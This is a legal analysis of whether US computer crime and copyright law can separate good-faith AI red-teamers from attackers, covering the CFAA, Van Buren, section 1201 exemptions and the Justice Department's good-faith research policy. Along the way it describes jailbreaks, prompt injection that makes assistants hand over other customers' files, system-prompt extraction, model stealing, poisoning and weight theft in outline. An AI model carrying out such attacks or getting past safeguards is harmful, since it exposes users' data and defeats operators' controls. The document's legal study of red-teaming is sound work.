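# Can Tests of Intent Tell AI Safety Testers from Attackers?

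## What does computer crime law ask about a person's state of mind?

People who look for faults in AI models often do the same things as people who want to exploit those faults. Two people might send the same model the same jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block, such as working malware. One reports the result to the company that runs the model, and the other uses the malware. The company's logs would have looked the same for both when they sent the jailbreak.

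The person who reports is a tester, someone who probes an AI system as an adversary would, but to find, report or fix its faults. The person who uses the malware is an attacker, who probes in the same way for gain or to cause harm. Testers call their work red teaming. Besides jailbreaks, they use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email, web page or document so that a model reading it acts against the wishes of its user or operator. Some testers work for the company or at its invitation, but many do not.

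Safety testers and attackers use overlapping methods, so an obvious way to tell them apart is by what each person meant to do. For most crimes, the prosecutor must prove a state of mind, called the mental element, as well as the act. The main U.S. federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 and which is now section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code.

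Whether a jailbreak by itself breaks that law is a separate question, which depends on what counts as access. The mental element is easier to see where the access is plainly forbidden, so suppose both people go further and use prompt injection to make a company's AI assistant hand over files from another customer's account. The tester reads two files, stops and tells the company, while the attacker sells the files.

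### The offences

The CFAA contains several crimes, each with its own mental element. These matter most to testers:

| Offence | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the result | Longest sentence, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2), obtaining information | Intentional | Nothing to prove | 1 year, or 5 with aggravating facts |
| (a)(4), computer fraud | Knowing | Intent to defraud | 5 years |
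| (a)(5)(A), damage by sending code or commands | No access needed, but a knowing transmission | Intentional damage | 1 year, 10 with a listed harm, more for serious injury or death |
| (a)(5)(B), damage after a break-in | Intentional | Reckless damage | 1 year, or 5 with a listed harm |
| (a)(5)(C), damage and loss after a break-in | Intentional | Nothing to prove | 1 year |

Under (a)(2), it is a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization, or to exceed authorized access, and thereby obtain information from a "protected computer", which in practice means any computer connected to the internet. The Department of Justice's *Prosecuting Computer Crimes* (2015), a manual for federal prosecutors, counts looking at a file without copying it as obtaining information. The offense does not require that anyone suffer a loss. The tester and the attacker with the customer's files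 both meet all of these conditions.

Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986 because the Senate committee wanted to spare people whose access was "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless". A tester whose injection pulled up a stranger's files by accident would therefore have a good argument, but one who wrote the injection to find out whether it could reach those files would not.

Purpose does affect how serious the crime is. The one-year maximum sentence under (a)(2) rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, or to further another crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). It also rises if the information was worth more than $5,000. The attacker who sold the files clearly acted for financial gain. But a tester who hopes for a bug bounty, the reward that some companies pay for reported faults, is also after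 money, and on a plain reading the law makes no exception for money honestly earned.

The fraud offence in (a)(4) comes closer to a test of bad intent. The prosecutor has to show that the person meant to defraud, that the access furthered the fraud, and that the person got something of value. The senators behind it wanted to distinguish computer theft from computer trespass. They considered the case of an intruder who, much like a tester, gains nothing except the knowledge of how to break in, and wrote that the law should treat it as "a simple trespass". That spares the tester a fraud charge, though trespass is still a crime.

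The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, drew the same distinction in 1997 in the case of Czubinski, an Internal Revenue Service employee who had broken agency rules by looking up the tax records of friends and political rivals. The court threw out his fraud convictions because prosecutors had proved nothing beyond "idle curiosity". Other courts have defined fraud more loosely. In *Shurgard*, a civil case from 2000, a district court in Washington State held that "fraud" in (a)(4) means wrongdoing. If courts applied that definition in criminal cases, (a)(4) would do much less to separate testers from attackers, because almost any knowing trespass is wrongdoing of a sort.

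The damage offences in (a)(5) are ordered from the most demanding mental-state requirement to the least. Under (A), the prosecutor must prove that the person meant to cause damage. Under (B), the prosecutor must prove that the person broke in intentionally and was reckless about the damage, which roughly means taking a risk they knew about. Under (C), the break-in must be intentional and must result in damage and loss. The Department of Justice describes (C) as a rule about negligent damage, but the text does not include the word "negligently" or specify any other state of mind about the damage.

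A careful tester has little to fear from (A). The other two pose more risk because the statute defines "damage" broadly, to include altering data or a program and making a system unavailable to its users, even briefly. In *United States v. Middleton* (2000), part of the damage was that a user raised his own permissions on a system. Red teamers routinely do this to see how far an attack could go. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest in *AI Gone Rogue* that (B) might even apply to companies whose AI agents break into outside systems during tests, though no court has ruled on the point.

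Another offence, (a)(7), requires an intent to extort. It covers someone who threatens to leak customer files unless the company pays, but not someone who reports a security flaw and asks whether there is a reward.

### Intent and motive

Lawyers distinguish intent from motive, and this distinction causes much of the trouble for testers. Someone who climbs through a neighbour's window to check a smoke alarm intends to climb through the window, and their motive is worry about fire. A tester who knowingly enters a closed system likewise intends the access, however good the reason for it. The Department of Justice says of the separate offence of trespassing in non-public federal computers, (a)(3), that "there are no benign intrusions into government computers".

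The best-known example is *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeal decided by the Second Circuit. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, had found several security defects in the computers that then made up the internet. To demonstrate them, he wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. He did not want it to disrupt anything, so he designed it to use little computing time and to check whether each computer was already running a copy. If the computer reported that it was, the worm normally moved on. But an administrator could block the worm by making a computer always report a copy, so Morris programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that report.

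That ratio was far too high. Copies piled up and machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

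On appeal, Morris argued that prosecutors should have had to prove that he intended the harm as well as the access. At that time it was a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorization and thereby cause loss of $1,000 or more, and the dispute was over whether "intentionally" applied to the loss too. Prosecutors said that a comma separated the word from the part about harm. The judges did not think the comma settled the question, so they compared the wording with the 1984 version, in which Congress had put "knowingly" before both the access and the harm. In the 1986 version, Congress stated the mental element only before the access. A House committee had described the crime as "malicious damage", and the judges acknowledged that some of the legislative record supported Morris, but they held that intent to access was enough.

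The court also rejected the argument that Morris, who had accounts at several universities, had only exceeded his authorization. He had used a hole in the mail program to get into other people's computers, rather than using the program to send mail, and the worm also guessed passwords.

Congress has since rewritten the provision, but the point about access still holds. A prosecutor today would probably charge someone who released such a worm under (B) or (C), unless there was proof that the person meant to cause the crashes. Morris is an imperfect comparison for a modern tester because he released the worm from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide where it came from, made it hard to remove, and let it spread to computers whose owners knew nothing about it. The Second Circuit did not have to consider someone who tested one system gently and reported the result the same day, but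 nothing in its reasoning would excuse that person if the access was unauthorized and the loss was large enough.

### What Van Buren changed

Purpose also used to matter as a limit on permission. Many courts held that people who were allowed to use a computer exceeded their authorized access if they used it for a reason the owner had forbidden. In 2010, the Department of Justice wrote that these were the least controversial improper-purpose cases, at least where the owner had attached the limit to the access itself. One of its examples was a database that police officers could consult only for official business.

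The Supreme Court considered almost exactly that situation in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021, No. 19-783). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a database in exchange for money. The majority held that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to that person, such as particular files, folders or databases. Van Buren was entitled to use the database, so he won, six votes to three, despite his improper motive. The Congressional Research Service explains in its briefing for Congress, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), that someone who may obtain information for certain purposes does not violate the CFAA by obtaining it for others.

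*Van Buren* helps testers who stay inside the areas open to them, even if the owner would hate what they are doing there. It helps corrupt insiders like Czubinski just as much. The Department of Justice once thought prosecutors could charge conduct like his under (a)(2), but his own password opened the tax records, so that charge would probably fail now. The decision doesn't help a tester who reads another customer's files, because the justices made the test depend on where people go in the system, whatever their reasons.

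### Where good faith can count

Good faith can matter in criminal law as part of a crime's definition, as a defence, or as a reason for a prosecutor not to bring a case. Which of these applies determines who has to prove it and how strong the proof must be.

If bad faith is an element of the crime, the prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. This rule covers the intent to defraud in (a)(4). It also covers the facts that make an (a)(2) offence a five-year crime, since the Supreme Court held in *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000) that a jury must find any fact, other than an earlier conviction, that raises the maximum sentence. For the basic (a)(2) offence, good faith matters only as an honest mistake about permission. A tester who wrongly believed that the company had opened an account for testing may not have intended to enter without authorization. The Department of Justice's charging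 policy, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, requires federal prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. This doesn't help a tester who knew that the files belonged to a stranger but sincerely thought that research was legal, because the requirement concerns knowledge of the facts rather than the law.

A defence applies after the prosecutor has proved the crime. The defendant must then produce evidence of an excuse or justification and, for many defences, prove it, usually by showing that it is more likely than not. Congress did not include a defence for security research in the CFAA. The only exemption in the U.S. Code for beneficial work of this kind covers the lawfully authorized activities of law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

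That leaves the prosecutor's discretion. Under its charging policy, the Department of Justice tells its lawyers to decline a case if the evidence shows good-faith security research, but defendants cannot enforce that policy. Nobody formally bears a burden of proof, because no judge or jury decides whether the policy applies, but in practice a tester would be wise to have evidence of good faith ready.

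A company can sue even if prosecutors decline to bring charges. Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator within two years if the conduct involved one of five listed harms, usually a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. The plaintiff must prove the violation, but only by the civil standard of more likely than not. Pfefferkorn (2022) points out in *Shooting the Messenger* that "loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence. A company that spends $5,000 investigating and patching a hole can therefore try to recover the money from the outsider who reported it, even though the patch would have been an ordinary business expense if its own staff had found the hole.

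In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court suggested that loss should mean technological harm typical of hacking. According to Pfefferkorn, lower courts have followed that suggestion only where their own precedents already supported it, and even those courts count patching costs as loss. Pfefferkorn proposes that Congress stop counting patching costs when they are the only loss, and require plaintiffs who don't meet the loss threshold to pay the other side's legal fees. Neither change would require a court to determine the tester's state of mind.

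### What a reliable test would have to do

A test of intent can fail by treating testers as attackers or by clearing attackers who have learned to describe themselves as researchers. The first error can do harm even without a conviction, because an investigation or a lawsuit can be enough to stop someone's work. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, and the burden of proof affects which is more common. Some attackers will go free if prosecutors must prove bad faith beyond reasonable doubt, while requiring defendants to prove good faith means that some honest testers who kept poor records will lose.

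A reliable test must also let people predict its answer before they act. A federal court in California made a related point in *United States v. Drew* (2009), where prosecutors had treated breaching a website's terms of service as a crime under (a)(2). The judge found that such a rule would give "too much discretion to the police and too little notice to citizens". A tester has to decide whether to send the injection before anyone has looked into the tester's motives, so a standard that becomes clear only when a prosecutor applies it is of little use.

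The basic offence in (a)(2) applies fairly predictably once it is clear which parts of a system are closed. It covers most attackers who break into those parts, but it also covers uninvited testers who do the same thing. What happens to those testers then depends on the prosecutor and the company.

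## Is testing an AI model hacking in the first place?

Intent matters only once it is clear that the act could be an offence, and merely typing prompts into a chatbot may not be unauthorized access. If it isn't, a tester doesn't need a good-faith defence, but an attacker who types the same prompts hasn't committed unauthorized access either.

In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) applied the CFAA to eight kinds of attack on machine-learning systems. They imagined an attacker who is a legitimate customer of a paid online service, such as one that recognises images. The attacker can send queries and read the answers, but cannot see the training data or the algorithm. The terms of service, which they based on Google's, forbid customers to reverse engineer the service, disrupt it or build databases from its output.

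Federal appeals courts disagreed at that time about when a customer exceeds authorized access. Under the broad reading, which four of them had adopted, breaking the terms of service could be enough. Under the narrow reading, which three had adopted, the customer had to get around a technical barrier to reach information that was closed to them for any purpose. The authors gave an answer for each reading, and another for the offence of intentional damage:

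| Attack | What the person does | (a)(2), narrow reading | (a)(2), broad reading | (a)(5)(A), damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model misjudges it | No | No | No |
| Model inversion | Works out private features of the training data from the answers | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a certain record was in the training data | No | Possible | No |
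| Model stealing | Builds a copy of the model from its answers | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming | Gets the model to do a task it was not built for | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | Feeds in material that corrupts later training | No | Possible | Yes |
| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a model or its code before others download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Software exploit | Uses a flaw in the software underneath the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

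The supply-chain attack and the software exploit are ordinary hacking with an AI system as the target. In the other six attacks, the customer only sends queries or feedback through a channel open to customers, so nobody gets past a technical barrier. Some of these attacks can still do real harm. Researchers recovered patients' genetic markers by querying a model used in personalised medicine. Others got ransomware past the antivirus program Cylance by adding harmless code from an online gaming repository.

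The table's least convincing answer is on reprogramming and damage. In the authors' example, researchers made an image classifier count squares, and the authors thought this impaired the system's integrity. They found no damage when a model mistook ransomware for harmless software, although that model was also doing something its owner didn't want. In both cases the next customer gets the same model as before. When three of the four authors returned to the subject in 2024, they put more weight on whether an attack affects other users, which seems a better test.

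Siva Kumar and colleagues expected and wanted the Supreme Court to choose the narrow reading in *Van Buren*. They argued that criminal penalties for breaking terms of service mostly deter researchers, because researchers read the terms and hold back while attackers ignore them. A company that loses money through a breach of its terms can still sue under state contract law.

The 2021 decision removed most of the risk in the broad column, because a forbidden purpose no longer turns permitted access into a crime. Some risk remains because the justices left open, in a footnote, whether only a technical barrier can close off part of a system or whether a contract can too. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* describes the disagreement among the courts as not completely resolved.

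### Which parts of a model are closed?

The justices in *Van Buren* compared permission to a gate that is either up or down. On an office computer, it is easy to tell which files and folders are behind a closed gate. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar tried to work out what the equivalent would be in a language model.

In a typical application, the customer's prompt goes through a safety filter. The application then adds hidden instructions from the company, called a system prompt, and passes everything to the model. The model's answer goes through another filter before the customer sees it. Customers have permission to use the input box, but everything that gets through the first filter reaches the model, so it is hard to say where their permission ends.

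The wording of *Van Buren* supports two answers. In some passages, the justices wrote about "entering" an area of a computer. On this view, a customer who types into the permitted box and gets a secret back has not entered anything. Albert and colleagues compare such a person to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks someone inside into revealing confidential information. Under other passages, obtaining information located in an off-limits area is enough, whatever the route. The statute's definition fits those passages better, since it covers people who use permitted access "to obtain or alter information" they are not entitled to. But it doesn't settle what puts information off limits, which could require a password or perhaps only a content filter.

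Albert and colleagues concluded that there is a reasonable but not certain case that prompt injection violates the CFAA, even when done as good-faith security testing. They use "prompt injection" to include jailbreaks. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, also argued that some forms may break federal law. One argument for liability is that prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an intruder types database commands into a website's form and the database carries them out. The legal scholar Orin Kerr considers SQL injection unauthorized access. The comparison is imperfect because a well-built website keeps a visitor's text apart from its own commands, whereas a language model receives the company's instructions and the customer's prompt as one stream of text.

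Albert and colleagues also suggest that liability would widen if courts regarded a model as just a powerful database, but it seems at least as likely to narrow. If the whole model is one database and the customer has permission to query it, the customer has no internal barrier to bypass.

### Six acts

This uncertainty matters more for some actions than for others. The person's purpose doesn't determine whether they violated (a)(2) in any of the six cases below, though it can matter for other offences.

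A customer who jailbreaks a model through their own account has authorized access, so a prosecutor would have to show that they exceeded it. That is difficult if the output is malware or bomb-making instructions that the model composed, because the text wasn't in a file or folder closed to the customer. The argument is stronger if the prompt extracts something the company had hidden, such as the system prompt, or private data that the model memorised in training. The damage offences are unlikely to apply in either case, because courts generally don't treat disclosing information as damage, and (a)(5)(B) and (C) cover only people who had no authorization. That could change if the prompt corrupts the service for other users.

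Even so, companies have described prompting as hacking. In February 2024, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss the *New York Times*'s copyright suit, claiming that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use.

A person accused of hacking over a prompt might also invoke freedom of speech. In 2008 the Massachusetts transit authority tried to stop students from giving a talk about how to ride the subway for free. It argued that the talk would transmit "information" that caused damage under (a)(5)(A). The judge suggested at a hearing that "information" has a more technical meaning in that provision, closer to code, but the case settled without a written opinion. Albert and colleagues think that someone who typed a plain English prompt could make a similar argument. It would be harder to win, because the students were addressing an audience, while a prompt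 goes to a computer to make it do something. The argument would work equally well for a tester and an attacker who typed the same words.

The second act is evading rate limits, which cap how many prompts a customer can send in a given time. Large tests soon reach these limits, so some testers open extra accounts. The extra accounts give access to the same model as the first, so it is hard to identify a closed area that the tester has entered. In *Sandvig v. Sessions*, researchers who planned to create fake accounts on employment websites, against the sites' terms, challenged the CFAA. The court found in 2020 that their plans would not make them criminally liable.

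Someone the company has banned is in a weaker position. ZwillGen's *Federal Court Rules Cease-and-Desist Letter Insufficient to Revoke Authorization for CFAA Claim* (2024) reports on a California case in which the cosmetics company L'Occitane had sent a letter withdrawing permission to visit its public website. The court held that a letter was not enough when the site had no technical barrier. Most AI services do have a barrier, because they require a login, and a prosecutor could fairly argue that a banned customer who returns under another name has bypassed it.

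Purpose can matter if the extra traffic slows or crashes the service. In *Pulte Homes* (2011), the Sixth Circuit treated a union's flood of calls and emails as damage because they made a company's systems harder to use. Liability under (a)(5)(A) would then depend on whether the person sending the prompts meant to disrupt the service or only wanted more answers.

Prompt injection that exposes other users' data comes much closer to ordinary hacking. Another customer's files are clearly off limits, and the tester knows it. The tester would have to argue that the AI assistant, which had permission to open the files, was the one that accessed them. A court that reads *Van Buren* as being about obtaining information would reject that argument.

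The tester has a better defence if they hide the instructions in a web page and wait for a stranger's assistant to read it. Albert and colleagues consider liability less likely here, because an innocent user does the accessing by accident. A prosecutor could answer that the user was only a conduit. The authors raise this idea for poisoned training data and call it novel, but under a general rule of federal criminal law, anyone who willfully causes another person to do what would otherwise be a crime is already punishable as if they had done it themselves. Testers can avoid most of the problem by injecting from one of their own accounts into another, so that the test extracts no stranger's data.

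The fourth act is copying a model through its outputs, called model stealing in the 2020 paper. The person sends many queries and trains a new model on the answers. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers copied models hosted by Microsoft, IBM, Google and others with more than 80% accuracy, for less than $3. Because the person receives only what the service returns to paying customers, there has been little basis since *Van Buren* for calling the access unauthorized. This equally protects an academic who wants to know how easy copying is and a rival who wants the product without the cost of developing it. The company would have to rely on its contract with the rival, or perhaps on trade secret law.

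Using a stolen key is a much clearer case. A key is a password that lets a program use a paid service, and someone who uses another customer's key without permission has no authorization. Microsoft alleged this kind of conduct in its suit over Azure OpenAI. A tester who finds a key in published code and sends one prompt to see whether it still works has, on a plain reading, committed the same basic offence. Only an honest mistake about permission would help the tester. Reporting the key without trying it carries no such risk.

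The sixth act is taking a model's weights from a server. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without going through the company. Exploiting a software flaw to reach them is unauthorized access on either reading of the CFAA. A tester who gets in, looks at the file and leaves has still obtained information. Copying the file is not damage in itself, so charges under (a)(5) would depend on what the intruder altered or disrupted while getting to it.

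Even here, the result depends on the gate, not on how bad the act is. An employee who has permission to open the weights and sends them to a competitor probably doesn't violate (a)(2) after *Van Buren*, though they may well be guilty of stealing a trade secret. If a company leaves the weights on a public server with no password, a stranger who downloads them has a good argument that there was no gate.

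### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Some of the same tests could also fall under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it unlawful to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, which can include software. Circumvention is a crime only if the person acts willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, but someone injured by a violation can sue without proving either. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One exemption covers good-faith security research, as long as the tester lawfully acquired the device or has the system owner's authorization.

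In the cycle that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI models. Supporters, including a group of academics, the Hacking Policy Council and the security company HackerOne, wanted it to cover other "trustworthiness" research too, such as research into discrimination, sexual imagery and copyright infringement, because they doubted that the security exemption covered such flaws. They said that account requirements, rate limits and safeguards hindered this research, and that researchers held back for fear of losing their accounts or facing legal action. The Department of Justice's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office about the value of AI safety research.

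Opponents, including groups representing copyright owners and app developers, called the proposal far too broad. They also said its supporters had not identified any technical measure that researchers needed to circumvent.

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, gave her reasons in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but she found that the obstacles came from the companies' control over their closed platforms. A company can suspend an account, change a model in the middle of a study or refuse to sell more usage, and an exemption from section 1201 would not prevent any of this.

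The supporters' own evidence also did not show that section 1201 had stopped research. A jailbreak study excluded Baidu's chatbot Ernie from its main experiments because repeated attempts led to account suspensions, but did not cite section 1201 as a deterrent. When Midjourney banned Reid Southen, who was testing whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted material, he opened two more accounts and completed the project. Perlmutter found no concrete example of research abandoned because of section 1201.

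She also concluded that the researchers were probably not circumventing anything. Logins control access, but most district courts have held that entering valid credentials without permission is not circumvention, because the person uses the login in the normal way. Using a stolen key might therefore not violate section 1201, even though it is a clear case under the CFAA. Rate limits only require people to hold off on sending more requests, so a tester who spaces out requests is complying with the limit.

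Perlmutter reasoned that safeguards do not effectively control access because a nearly infinite variety of prompts gets past them. She added that a jailbreak prompt goes through the same process as any other prompt and doesn't disable anything. This is less persuasive than her point about logins. Filters let most prompts through because most prompts are harmless, and someone who disguises a forbidden request may still have bypassed the filter. The statute defines circumvention to include avoiding or bypassing a measure, as well as disabling it.

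The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency the Register must consult, supported an exemption. It agreed with her about extra accounts and rate limits. But in its view, a researcher who jailbreaks a model to extract a system prompt it was trained not to reveal does circumvent a technical measure. Extracting hidden system prompts is also among the hardest cases under the CFAA, so much the same act is the most uncertain under both laws.

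NTIA gave more weight than Perlmutter did to researchers' statements that section 1201 discouraged them. NTIA wanted to drop the requirement that testers have the owner's authorization, since most of the research takes place without it. Perlmutter had serious reservations because the change would cover testing on other people's servers, and she would have had to consider the risk of abuse and the costs to the companies. NTIA also asked her to read the existing security exemption as covering at least some trustworthiness research, and she declined.

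IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the final rule left the exemption out. The refusal rested partly on the view that testers' work was probably already lawful under section 1201, so it was less of a defeat for them than it sounds. Perlmutter warned that an exemption could wrongly imply that similar work outside its terms was illegal. Still, a court might side with NTIA on system prompts, and a researcher in that case would have no exemption under which a good-faith purpose mattered.

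In the next cycle, now under way, the Copyright Office sorted the petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes in a notice of October 28, 2026. The office's overview page, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, names only Class 8, on repair, so it does not show whether any class covers AI research. The Register intends to recommend renewing the exemption for security research and every other existing exemption except one for medical device repair, which drew opposition. Supporters of new exemptions have until December 7, 2026 to file evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027 to respond.

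## What does the Justice Department's good-faith policy protect?

The CFAA has no defence for security research, so an uninvited tester who breaks it depends on federal prosecutors deciding not to bring a case. Section 9-48.000 of the Justice Manual, the Department of Justice's internal rulebook, sets out how they should decide. On May 19, 2022, the department replaced its 2014 policy and, for the first time, directed prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. In the announcement, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that the department had "never been interested in prosecuting" such research.

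Joan, a hypothetical doctoral student, pays for an ordinary chatbot account. She wants to know how often the chatbot ranks job applicants lower when only the name on the application changes, and how often it gives usable instructions for making a poison. Its safeguards normally block both requests, so she writes several hundred jailbreaks. Nobody invited her to do this, and the terms of service forbid it. She plans to send her results to the company and then publish them in her thesis.

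### Before good faith comes up

Good faith is the last of eight factors that a prosecutor weighs, and Joan's case would probably end before the prosecutor reached it. She has an account, so the likely charge would be exceeding authorized access. Under the manual, prosecutors can bring that charge only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as files or user accounts, and the person knowingly entered an area that was closed to them in all circumstances.

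Terms of service don't normally create such a division. The Department of Justice rules out charging someone solely for breaking the terms of a web service that anyone can sign up for, free or paid. It makes a narrow exception for contracts that completely bar a person from particular files, folders, databases or accounts. For federal prosecutors, this settles much of the question the Supreme Court left open in its *Van Buren* footnote.

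Joan's breach of the terms is therefore not enough to charge her with exceeding access, whatever her reasons. Someone who used the same jailbreak because they wanted to poison a relative would have the same protection from that charge, though not from others.

Her position would be worse if her prompts pulled out another customer's conversations. The manual's example of a chargeable case is a person who is allowed to access only their own account on a web service but accesses someone else's. It is less clear whether extracting the chatbot's hidden system prompt would be chargeable. A prosecutor could argue that the company had configured the chatbot to block access to it, and under the manual a barrier can count even if it fails to keep people out.

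The Department also considers people unauthorized once they have received and understood an unambiguous written demand from the company to stop. That is stricter than the California court's ruling on L'Occitane's letter. If Joan carried on after such a letter, she would need the policy's protection for research.

### What the good-faith clause requires

Under the policy, prosecutors should decline a case if the available evidence shows that the person's "conduct consisted of, and the defendant intended, good-faith security research". The evidence has to show both the conduct and the intent. Someone who meant to do research but recklessly wiped a hospital's records could fail the conduct requirement, and a thief whose break-in looked like a careful test would fail the intent requirement.

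The instruction to decline prosecution applies only if the evidence shows good faith, so a prosecutor who can't tell whether Joan was a researcher isn't instructed to drop the case, even though the same doubt would help her at trial.

The definition of good-faith security research has several parts, and only some of them concern what the person was trying to do:

| Part of the definition | What it concerns | Joan's position |
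|---|---|---|
| Accessing a computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction | Purpose | Probably fine, if a thesis counts as part of research |
| Of "a security flaw or vulnerability" | The subject of the test | Good for poison instructions, doubtful for bias |
| In a manner "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public" | Mostly conduct | Fine if she plans carefully |
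| Findings "used primarily" to promote security or safety | What the person does afterwards, and why | Probably fine, depending on what she publishes |

The definition is also partly circular, because it requires good-faith research to consist of "good-faith testing". If a prosecutor doubts Joan's honesty, that phrase won't help resolve the doubt.

### Where the definition came from

The Department borrowed its definition of good-faith security research from copyright law. It cites the U.S. Copyright Office's 2021 recommendation on section 1201 exemptions, in which Perlmutter defined the term. The manual attributes the definition to her, but the Department changed the wording.

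Perlmutter's version covers access to a "computer program" in "an environment designed to avoid any harm", when the findings promote the security or safety of "devices or machines". The Department changed "computer program" to "computer" and "environment" to "manner", and added "online services" to "devices or machines". It also dropped a condition that the findings must not be used or kept in a way that facilitates copyright infringement. These changes help Joan, because she can't move the company's chatbot into a laboratory but can control how she tests it, and the chatbot is an online service.

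The Department also left out the copyright exemption's requirement of lawful acquisition or the owner's authorization. Keeping it would have made the policy nearly useless for people who test other people's servers, because a tester with full permission needs little protection against a charge of unauthorized access.

The borrowed words were already controversial. In the 2021 proceeding, a group of researchers including the computer scientist J. Alex Halderman asked Perlmutter to remove the limits containing "solely" and "primarily". HackerOne supported them with a survey of 3,150 hackers, whose reasons for hacking included wanting a challenge, doing good and showing off. The researchers feared that a company could use any such extra motive against them in court. NTIA agreed that both limits should be removed.

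Perlmutter kept both limits because she thought the researchers' fears were based on speculation and implausible readings. She repeated the Office's 2018 guidance that the exemption covers teaching, academic discussion and scholarship because they ordinarily follow from research. The Justice Department's computer crime section had also defended both limits, so the Department knew about the objections when it adopted the same words the next year.

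Under Perlmutter's reading of "solely," Joan's thesis doesn't count against her. That seems right, because the doctorate is her reason for doing the research, not a separate use of the access. If she had also copied a customer list for a friend's business, she would not have used the access solely for testing. But Perlmutter was interpreting a copyright rule, and the Department didn't include her guidance in the manual, so a prosecutor could read "solely" more strictly.

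### Avoiding harm and using the findings

The harm requirement concerns how a person designs the test, so a careful test can still qualify if it goes wrong, and a careless one might not qualify even if it hurts nobody. Joan could use invented job applicants, space out her requests to avoid slowing the service, and store any poison instructions securely. The clause mentions harm to "individuals or the public", so the company's embarrassment at her results shouldn't count.

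A prosecutor can check much of this from her test plan and logs, but this evidence is better at separating careful people from careless ones than testers from attackers. Someone who wants the poison for a murder may send a single polite prompt and cause no harm until weeks later.

The requirement about use is better at catching that person, but it depends on what happens after the access. While Joan is still testing, she has only plans for her findings. The word "primarily" allows her to benefit from the results as long as their main use is to make chatbots or their users safer.

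Publishing working jailbreaks would be riskier, because attackers could copy them. Perlmutter assured researchers that they were generally not responsible for what other people did with their findings, but she was talking about copyright infringement, and the Department left that part of the definition out. The manual doesn't explain how to treat a researcher whose honest publication helps a criminal. Joan would have a stronger case if she reported the jailbreaks first and published her success rates without the prompts that still worked.

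Bias presents a further difficulty because the findings must promote the security or safety of a class of online services or "those who use" them. If an employer uses the chatbot to rank applicants, it treats the applicants unfairly, and they may never have used it. Joan could answer that a less biased chatbot is a safer service, but "safety" usually has a narrower meaning in computer security.

### Is a biased answer a security flaw?

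The phrase "security flaw or vulnerability" causes the most trouble for AI safety work. In the manual, the Department says it enforces the CFAA to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information in computer systems. A chatbot that marks down an applicant because of their name doesn't leak a secret, corrupt a file or go offline. The Department adopted the definition six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the text shows no sign that anyone had this kind of fault in mind.

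The best argument for Joan starts with the point that a jailbreak exposes a weakness in the safeguard the company built to block certain answers, much as a disguised virus exposes a weakness in a scanner. This works well for the poison instructions, since the safeguard exists to block answers like those.

It works less well for bias, which a chatbot can show in reply to an ordinary question. But in that case Joan hasn't bypassed anything and hardly needs the policy. She needs it mainly when she gets past a safeguard, and a security researcher would report that flaw in its own right. A prosecutor could still reply that she broke the safeguard only to measure bias, and so was not acting "solely" to test a security flaw. She would do better to design the study to test the safeguard as well, and to write that down before starting.

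In the 2021 copyright proceeding, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports open-source software, wanted the exemption to mention privacy research. The Department's computer crime section and the security company Rapid7 said this was unnecessary because the wording already covered it. Perlmutter agreed. She noted that the exemption was not limited to security flaws involving particular subjects, and that it covered weaknesses included deliberately by the maker as well as accidental ones. A supporter of AI safety research could also argue that the same wording should extend to harmful behaviour that a model learned in training.

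That comparison is limited, because Rapid7 argued that exposing personal information is a common security risk, and biased rankings are not. In 2024, Perlmutter also declined to read the security exemption as covering trustworthiness research. So the policy probably covers Joan's work on poison instructions but may not cover her work on bias.

If she fell outside the definition, she would lose only the specific instruction that prosecutors decline to charge. They would still weigh the other seven factors, which include the sensitivity of the system, the harm done, any link to a larger crime and the need for deterrence, and a quiet bias study would give them little reason to charge her on any of these.

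### HackerOne's request for an AI policy

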